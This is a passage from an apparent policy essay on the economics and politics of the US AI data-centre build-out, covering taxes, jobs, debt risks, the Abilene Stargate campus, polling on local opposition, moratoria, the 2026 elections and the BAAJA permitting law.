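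In the Los Angeles Times, the economist Veronique de Rugy and the tax analyst Adam Michel take the market argument further and call for lower taxes on investment. They say that a developer with every permit will still abandon a project if taxes take too much of the return. They want companies to be able to deduct the full cost of buildings, equipment and research in the year they spend the money, and to see lower taxes on capital gains, dividends and business income. They expect an abundant economy to do more for poorer Americans than redistribution could.

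Congress permanently restored the immediate deduction for equipment in July 2025, and it is valuable to AI companies. The chips for a 1 GW site cost about $30 billion. At a 21% tax rate, deducting that cost at once saves $6.3 billion this year. Spreading the deduction over five years would save the same total, but at 7% interest those savings would be worth only about $5.5 billion today.

De Rugy and Michel's claim about poorer Americans depends on what the new equipment does. Workers usually earn more when they get better tools, because each produces more. If the equipment does the job without them, extra investment can raise output while lowering their pay.

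### What economists have measured

The build-out has so far raised American output much less than its size suggests. The country spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. He estimates that the build-out alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which create income abroad.

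*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman, for the first half of 2025, that gave a different impression of how much the economy depends on AI. The calculation removed investment in computers and software from GDP but not the imports that came with it, so the 2026 estimate is a better guide.

The stock market boom that accompanied the build-out doubles the effect to about 0.6%, since people who feel richer spend more. The stock gains go mainly to people who were already well off, because the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold.

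Furman's estimate leaves out any gain in productivity, which he thinks is beginning but is still small, but it includes the higher interest rates that hold back other building. Private investment apart from data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on factory construction fell by 22% in the past year. The end of an earlier factory boom probably explains some of that. Still, a movement that wants more homes and data centres should be concerned, because both need credit and electricians.

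The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

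The size of the gap depends on which years count as normal. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier put it at about three million by extending the faster trend of 2015 to 2019. The decline also began before AI could do much office work, and the report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

Comparing industries gives better evidence for an effect of AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a similar pattern in payroll records, where employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development.

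Researchers disagree about how much this explains. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, thinks AI may be partly responsible for unemployment among new graduates, which reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* discusses the same payroll study but concludes that AI doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates. Both could be right if AI has reduced hiring in a few occupations that are too small to explain the overall figures. Carollo and colleagues reach much the same view, though they finished most of their analysis in June and AI models have improved since.

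AI might lower pay instead of employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people use Anthropic's Claude for their tasks. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, but employment didn't fall. The lowest-paid quarter did worse, and there was no significant effect on top earners. This is the opposite of what the cheaper-services argument suggests we should hope for. But low-paid workers had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and those raises were ending anyway, so AI may not have caused the slowdown.

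### Debt as a cost of building fast

Large technology companies are borrowing heavily to build AI infrastructure. They will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a typical arrangement, a technology company helps set up a separate firm that borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it back. The separate firm owes the debt, but the technology company has promised to pay the rent or guaranteed the loan. Financing becomes circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. Lenders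 find it hard to know who would lose money if AI earned less than expected, and the Bank of England fears that trouble in one place will spread more easily.

The damage has been limited so far. Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, but other markets held up. In Furman's model, an end to the boom, including the loss of the AI stock gains, would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, without causing a recession. But the model leaves out the spread of losses from one lender to the next, which is how the Bank of England thinks a crisis might develop.

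People who own no AI shares may already be paying for AI through higher interest rates. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up rates around the world, though it doesn't say by how much. If it raised rates by only a tenth of a percentage point, a new 30-year mortgage of $400,000 at around 6.5% would cost about $26 more a month. That is far more than the roughly $9 a year that BAAJA's charging rules might save an average household on electricity.

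Faster permits raise this risk by letting companies commit more money before they know what customers will pay. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. But faster permits also lower the risk by shortening the time between borrowing and earning. A finished $44 billion site that waits a year for power costs its owners about $3.1 billion in interest at 7%.

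### A ledger for Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, a city of about 130,000 people, shows how the gains from one large project are split. The developer Crusoe is building it, Oracle leases it and OpenAI uses the computers. Most of the local figures below come from Texas Standard's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, which took the job and revenue estimates from Oracle.

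| Who | Gains | Costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| The companies | Income from the computing, and 85% off the city's property tax | Construction, debt, and the chance that demand disappoints |
| Workers | 9,000 construction jobs and about 1,000 lasting ones | Most of the jobs end when construction does |
| The city | About $30 million a year | Roads and emergency services for thousands of newcomers |
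| Residents | Better-funded services and busier shops | Scarcer and more expensive housing |

Nearly all the income goes to the site's owners. The first eight buildings should draw about 1.2 GW, so at Epoch AI's prices they cost around $53 billion. If investors earn 7% on that, they receive $3.7 billion a year, while a thousand permanent workers on an assumed $80,000 each receive a total of $80 million. There may be fewer jobs than that, because Crusoe's contract requires only 357, according to Save Abilene, an anonymous website that opposes the project.

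The city's $30 million is close to the forecast in The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) of just over $24 million a year once both phases were fully running. But the amount depends on how appraisers value the site. If the city's tax rate is 0.75%, each $1 billion of taxable value brings in $7.5 million, or about $1.1 million after the 85% discount. Appraisers would have to value the campus at nearly $27 billion for the city to get $30 million from property tax alone. Save Abilene says Oracle has protested a valuation of $200 million, which would bring in about $225,000. That valuation may cover only an early, unfinished part of the campus, but the dispute shows why a town should agree on the valuation method, or a minimum payment, before it signs.

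The school district could gain more than the city, since The Perryman Group forecast an extra $167 million a year in school property taxes. But Texas cuts state aid to districts as their local tax base grows and makes the richest ones send money back, so the state will probably end up with much of this money.

The outcome for residents depends mostly on whether they own their homes. Spread over the whole population, $30 million is about $230 a person, or $580 a year for a household of two and a half people. A rent increase of more than $48 a month would outweigh that. Texas Standard reports that the project has caused a housing crisis, so many tenants have probably lost overall, while homeowners can sell or rent out their homes for more. The timing makes this worse for tenants, because construction workers arrive years before most of the tax revenue. A city could require developers to house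 their workers from the start, as some in Abilene already do, without delaying the project.

Other towns face a similar bargain, usually on a smaller scale. Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers* quotes a mayor who expects $300 million over 25 years from one deal, and another who values a large tax base that puts very little strain on police and fire services. AJC's *Data Surge* (2026) notes that data centres often bring few permanent jobs, but that some counties in Northern Virginia have been able to cut property taxes. Most incentive agreements allow a town to recover its money if a company doesn't deliver, but it may struggle to do so. Kidder Mathews' *Fifty-Seven Jobs* found no verified case of a government recovering a disclosed sum from a data centre.

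### Remedies and their effect on construction

A tax on AI profits need not slow construction if companies can deduct their investment immediately. Suppose a site costs $100 and will bring in income worth $110 today. With a 30% tax, the deduction saves the company $30 at the start, and the government later takes $33 of the income. The company puts in $70 and gets back $77, a gain of 10%, the same as without the tax. Projects that were barely worth building before the tax are still worth building, and most of the revenue comes from unusually profitable projects.

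De Rugy and Michel's immediate deduction therefore makes a higher tax rate less harmful, although they want lower rates. Companies shouldn't also be able to deduct the interest on their loans, because taxpayers would then subsidise the borrowing that worries the Bank of England. New firms without profits would need a refund in place of the deduction. The main weakness is that companies can shift profits to countries with lower taxes.

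A tax on computing is harder to avoid, but it falls on every site, including those that make no profit. The simplest version taxes electricity consumption, which Kidder Mathews reports Virginia chose to do instead of repealing its sales tax exemption. At $5 per MWh, a 1 GW site would pay about $44 million a year, too little to stop anyone from building it. Raising $10 billion a year from the 192 TWh that American data centres used in 2024 would require a tax of about $52 per MWh. The same site would then pay $456 million a year, nearly 8% of the yearly cost of its chips if they last five years. That would slow some construction, and it would tax a hospital's use of AI at the same rate as the training of a frontier model. People who favour pacing could support a version that covers only the largest training runs.

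The public could also own part of the AI companies. In August 2025, the federal government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants. It could ask AI developers for shares in exchange for federal land. Developers would pay no cash, and the arrangement would cause no delay. But the public would share any losses, and a government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to be lenient in its safety tests. Holding non-voting shares in a separate fund would reduce that conflict of interest but not remove it.

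Public computing gives people a share of the capacity instead of the profits. Switzerland's public universities have already tried something like Schneier and Sanders's idea, training an open model, Apertus, on a state-funded supercomputer and releasing it in September 2025. A large American programme would have to compete with private developers for chips, transformers and turbines, so it would delay some of their sites while manufacturers remain short of capacity. Reserving part of a private site avoids this delay. If the government asked for 2% of a 5 GW cluster in return for faster permits, universities and small firms would get 100 MW of computing, worth about $4.4 billion at Epoch AI's prices.

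Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. If a worker goes from $70,000 to $50,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year for a limited time. A federal programme did this for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got them back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. Wage insurance wouldn't delay any construction, but it doesn't help graduates who never got hired, and the Burning Glass figures suggest that their problem has been more common so far than losing a job.

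Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, has a proposal that fits those figures better. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers bargain better when employers compete for them. Retraining might help some people change careers. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, estimate that about 11 million American workers may need to change occupation in the next decade, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, started with more than $500 million for training and related programmes, which is about $45 for each of those 11 million workers.

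Competition law deals most directly with the company that charges $90 for a $2 service. Regulators could block mergers, or stop cloud companies from favouring the AI developers they have invested in. Neither step affects permits, but a ban on such investments would slow construction, because cloud companies provide much of the money. Court cases can also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025. And if competition law leads to more frontier developers, it could intensify the race that advocates of pacing want to slow. Rules that make it easy for customers to switch between existing models would lower prices with less of that risk.

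## Keeping the consent of voters and towns

Data centres need approval from officials who answer to voters, and voters have quickly turned against the centres. In a Heatmap News poll in October 2026, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

### How opinion changed

NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition to a hypothetical data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August. All four surveys used the same wording. The August survey reached 2,045 registered voters by text message, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. In the first half of October, the polling firm Embold Research surveyed more than 2,500 people for Heatmap News' *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data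 Center* (2026), and opposition was 71%. Chance alone would rarely put two samples of this size more than about 2.7 points apart, so the fall is probably real, but it is small.

Other pollsters find more opponents than supporters, though their figures vary a lot. The Washington Times (2026) gives Gallup's results, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) gives CNBC's. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026) covers polls by Politico and ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres.

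| Poll, 2026 | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring | 70% | 27% | 3% | 72% |
| Politico, July | 41% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |
| CNBC, October | 63% | 13% | 24% | 83% |

Part of the variation comes from how many people took neither side. Gallup and CNBC also asked specifically about AI data centres, which seems to make people more hostile. Only 7% of Gallup's respondents strongly favoured one nearby. In the same month, Napolitan News Service (2026) described a data centre as something that powers the internet for remote work, telehealth and streaming, and 16% of voters strongly favoured one. Heatmap's respondents also liked data centres much better when they ran online banking or GPS.

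Opposition to local data centers has risen in polls that word the question differently. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 61% opposed in early summer, up 12 points from four months earlier. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* still found a majority opposed.

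Researchers disagree about what shapes people's opinions of data centres. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports on a survey that Stephen Ansolabehere designed for Harvard and MIT. It found that people's expectations about local quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. Harvard's Salata Institute quotes him saying that people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reaches the opposite conclusion from an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. Its researchers think people judged the other facilities on their merits but used the data centre to express their view of the AI industry.

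In the Annenberg survey, views of AI hardly changed over the four months in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. Dislike of AI may explain why opposition is high but can't easily explain why it grew so fast.

Most opponents are reacting to what they expect from data centres. Only 8% of Americans know that they live near one, according to Fortune (2026), and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people say they know a lot about them. Opinions based on so little could change again, but the trend in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, is discouraging for developers. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, and The Spokesman-Review describes a striking drop since then.

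In the ITIF poll, respondents favoured new housing by 58% to 15%, roads by 48% to 18% and solar farms by 47% to 22%. Data centres were the only type of project with more opponents than supporters. Americans have not turned against building in general, so the abundance movement could lose support if voters come to associate it mainly with data centres.

### Bans, pauses and lawsuits

Heatmap counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centres by August 2026. By March, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills for a moratorium, or temporary ban. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for new data centres for up to a year while officials study the centres' effects. The pause exempts applications that were already complete, though news reports often call it a statewide moratorium.

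The University of Virginia researchers say public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. At Epoch AI's prices, that would buy a little over 2 GW, less than half of what two cloud companies alone had under construction in 2026. Some of these projects might have failed anyway. In February, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) argued that grid delays were a far greater risk to the build-out than local opposition. That may still be true, but the paper predates most of the rise in opposition.

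Developers have begun to sue. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) reports that the developer DC Blox has asked a federal court to overturn Nashville's moratorium, which stopped it from building next to the city zoo. DC Blox says the city violated its rights to due process and equal protection by targeting it. Another developer has sued Wixom, Michigan, on similar grounds, and a property firm is challenging Urbana, Ohio, for rejecting its project.

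A short pause for a genuine study will probably survive such a challenge. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Courts usually accept an economic regulation if it has a rational purpose. Lawyers at Vorys, the firm behind the Urbana case, see better prospects for a challenge where a government singles out data centres without factual grounds or gives in to political pressure. A town that wants its pause to survive a challenge should therefore write down what it is studying and when it will finish.

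But a developer can get a ban lifted without winning in court. Hill County, Texas, adopted the state's first countywide moratorium in May and dropped it by mid-July, after the company behind an $80 million project sued. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School points out that these suits are fairly cheap to bring and costly for local governments to defend.

### Data centres in the November elections

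On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which tracked every measure, reports that this side took 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Most of these measures were on the ballot because opponents had organised, so the results don't show how an average town would vote.

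The wording mattered on ballots too. Support for restriction averaged 79% in votes on a specific project, 71% in votes on bans on projects above a certain size, and 51% in votes on measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on big developments. Restriction lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that required an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects but didn't mention data centres.

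It is less clear that data centres decided who won office. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in a survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot asked voters to name the most important issue, and only 3% chose data centres. TrueDot also asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably flipped few votes.

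It is hard to tell from the Texas governor's race whether voters wanted to pause data centre development, because those who did could have chosen either candidate. Gina Hinojosa, who won, promised to pause new projects, and Greg Abbott had temporarily frozen development that summer. Heatmap cites an estimate that Hinojosa's pause could affect up to 88 GW of planned capacity, but much of the planned capacity in Texas was never likely to open.

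Local politicians have clearer reasons to worry, whatever priorities voters report in national polls. In Independence, Missouri, the council voted 5 to 4 for a Nebius data centre with generous tax rebates. Two of the five supporters were up for re-election, and both lost their primaries. Voters then recalled a third supporter, with 68% in favour.

### The coalition behind BAAJA

Congress passed BAAJA a few weeks after this election, so the vote is a good test of how much support faster building still has. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House 249 to 176 on 1 December. Blum reports that 46 House Democrats voted for it, though most voted against. If those 46 had voted no, the bill would have failed 203 to 222.

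Supporters on each side gave something up. Republicans and the oil and gas industry got faster pipeline approvals, fewer lawsuits and weaker state powers over water. They accepted more federal control over power lines and a protection for existing permits that covers wind and solar farms as well as pipelines. Democrats who voted yes got the power line provisions, the permit protection and the rules that charge data centres for the grid. They gave up most of the remedies that environmental groups had used in NEPA cases. Data centre companies will pay more for the grid but should get power sooner.

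The deal split two groups that usually work together. Wind and solar companies wanted the power lines, while environmental groups didn't want to give up lawsuits and had little trust in the officials who would use the new powers. Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice Action, objected to giving Trump "two years of greater power with fewer guardrails". Jason Grumet, chief executive of the American Clean Power Association, welcomed the law, as did union and business groups.

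Data centres were a political liability for the bill. Within hours of its release, opponents were planning to link the bill to data centres, according to a leaked transcript cited by Heatmap. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026) counts 185 groups that opposed the bill because they saw it as a favour to the industry. It also compares the bill with a September 2025 letter whose signatories included the Data Center Coalition, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress. The signatories wanted the SPEED Act's provisions, limits on state water certification, and faster approval of power lines with the costs falling on the customers who benefit, and BAAJA contains versions of all three.

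The comparison shows that the industry got what it asked for, but other groups wanted it too. ACORE, the renewable energy group, signed the same letter, and consumer advocates also want the customers who cause grid costs to pay for them. Still, the coalition may not stay united for another bill. Congress acted before the newly elected members took their seats, and Blum reports that any version of the bill looked less likely to pass under Democratic control next year.

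### Whether the movement serves the technology industry

On 4 December, the day after Trump signed BAAJA, *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors* (Regunberg, 2026) argued in The New Republic that the law had exposed abundance as a right-wing enterprise. The article quotes the White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller, who called the law "the biggest domestic policy victory in generations".

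Miller's praise is weak evidence about what the law does. Two of the four senators who introduced it, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, are Democrats. Regunberg's point about strategy is stronger. Abundance advocates had offered their programme as a way for Democrats to win power, but most House Democrats voted against the programme's largest federal achievement so far.

The New Republic's earlier article *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* makes the case about money and influence in more detail. The movement's 2025 conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing. Its speakers included Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, and a policy director from the chipmaker Nvidia. Two of the sponsors were trade associations with large technology companies as members. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, named AI as one of five core policy areas and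 left out public transport.

The article also points to an awkward inconsistency. Abundance writers criticise community meetings, air quality rules and lawsuits for blocking useful projects, and towns now use the same tools against data centres.

The writer was Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch. Gyauch-Lewis also wrote the group's articles on the subject and the main report on the movement's funding, so these sources aren't independent of one another. But most of the facts about speakers and sponsors are public and easy to check.

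Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement*, published a leaked fundraising pitch by Zack Rosen, founder of the Abundance Network. In it, Rosen claimed funding of $260 million a year: $120 million from John Arnold, a former hedge fund manager on Meta's board, $100 million from the former Microsoft executive Steve Ballmer, and $40 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Rosen confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the total was an estimate, that the figure for Arnold was wrong, and that actual grants were "probably closer to $40M".

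A fundraiser has an incentive to exaggerate a figure in a pitch and play it down afterwards. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, announced a $120 million abundance fund to spend over three years, or $40 million a year, although some of it goes to scientific research policy. Arnold's foundation gives money too, so the true total is probably somewhat above Rosen's lower figure and far below $260 million. Much of the money comes from people who made their fortunes in technology or help to run technology companies.

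Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the pro-abundance magazine The Argument, responded to the New Republic article by arguing that developers weren't having much trouble building data centres and didn't need a movement to help them. She added that the core groups' bills had nothing to do with data centres. Revolving Door Project's *An Argument with The Argument* (2026) quotes her and answers that local opposition had already blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars of projects. Both her points have become harder to defend since then, because there are now more than 530 local restrictions and a permitting law that helps to power data centres.

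She also argued that many people sincerely care about the dull rules that block homes and clean energy. Gyauch-Lewis accepts this and agrees with much of the movement's housing policy. Klein was open about his interest in technology. Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) quotes him saying that the book aimed to repair a "dysfunctional relationship" between liberals and technology.

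Technology donors clearly influence which subjects the movement takes up. It is harder to show that they dictate its positions, because some of them cost the industry money, such as IFP's demand for expensive security. Gyauch-Lewis suggests that abundance groups could answer the charge by explaining why a town may refuse a data centre but not a block of flats. The simplest explanation is that a town that refuses homes shuts out people who need somewhere to live, while a company can usually put its computers elsewhere.

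### Ways to win consent

Trump suggested in October that developers pay a "dividend" to the places where they build. The idea has some appeal, since Heatmap's respondents chose tax revenue as the best reason to support a data centre. The *Data Center Opinion Project*, from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked people who didn't support a local data centre what payment would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

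Suppose that 7,100 of a town's 10,000 adults don't support a project, and the developer offers every adult $10,000. If people do what they told the researchers they would, half of the 7,100 accept, and support rises from 2,900 to 6,450 adults, or about 65%. The offer costs $100 million, around 0.2% of the price of a 1 GW site.

People may not behave this way when the offer is real. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when they were also offered yearly compensation. Some had apparently seen acceptance as a civic duty and took the money as a bribe. Few Americans now see accepting a data centre as a civic duty, so payments may work better for data centres, especially if they also reach tenants, who gain little from lower property taxes.

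A binding local agreement lets a town ask for more than money. The developer signs a contract that may limit noise and water use, guarantee a minimum tax payment and require monitoring that residents can see. The contract should name the penalty for each breach and bind any later owner, because developers often sell or lease their sites. Voters seem to like enforceable terms. In Perry, Ohio, 87% voted for a measure that would require developers of very large data centres to post a bond before seeking a tax break. That doesn't prove the town would welcome a data centre that met the condition, but developers could start by offering to meet it.

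Early consultation costs less, but it only works if residents can still change the plan. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves. Secrecy makes the failure to listen worse. In Memphis, more than a dozen local officials signed confidentiality agreements about xAI's site, and some council members knew nothing about its operations. A town could refuse to sign such agreements, or at least insist on publishing the expected power and water demand before any vote. BAAJA's programme of technical advice for local governments may help small towns understand these agreements and figures.

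Residents who have a real say may ask for a smaller project. Most of the size limits on November's ballots applied to data centers above 25 MW, and at least one developer, Host Digital, tries to win local support by building "right-sized" ones (Heatmap News, *The Developer that Builds Local Support with 'Right-sized' Data Centers*, 2026). Smaller data centers could suit ordinary cloud services, but they aren't much use to a company that wants to train a frontier model on one campus.

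The remaining option is for a state to override local vetoes, as Michigan did for large wind and solar farms in 2023 and several states have done for housing. The usual argument is that a few neighbours shouldn't block something that most people in the state need. That argument doesn't work for data centres at present, because most people don't think they need them. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that in August 51% of Americans said new data centres were bad for the country and only 20% said they were good. A legislature taking up the question now might well restrict data centres further. Overriding towns would also confirm many voters' suspicion that nobody is listening to them.

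### One project that went ahead and one that didn't

Microsoft built a large data centre campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, on land that the village had prepared for a Foxconn factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer had promised 13,000 jobs in 2017, and the village borrowed heavily to buy land and install roads and water pipes, but Foxconn never built most of the factory. When Microsoft arrived, the site was already industrial, and the company's taxes would help repay a debt that residents already owed. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for 244 acres in neighbouring Caledonia after residents objected to the rezoning. The same company met different responses in adjoining villages, which suggests that the site and what the village stood to gain mattered more than Microsoft's reputation.

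In Prince William County, Virginia, developers wanted to build as many as 37 data centres beside the Manassas battlefield. The county board approved the rezoning in December 2023 after a hearing that lasted more than 24 hours. The chair had lost her primary to an opponent of the project, and a new board was about to take over. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge cancelled the rezoning because the county hadn't advertised the hearing properly. The Spokesman-Review reports that the county has since stopped defending the rezoning in court. If the county had advertised the hearing properly, the decision would probably have fallen to the new board. That board might well have refused, but the developers would have had their answer two years sooner.
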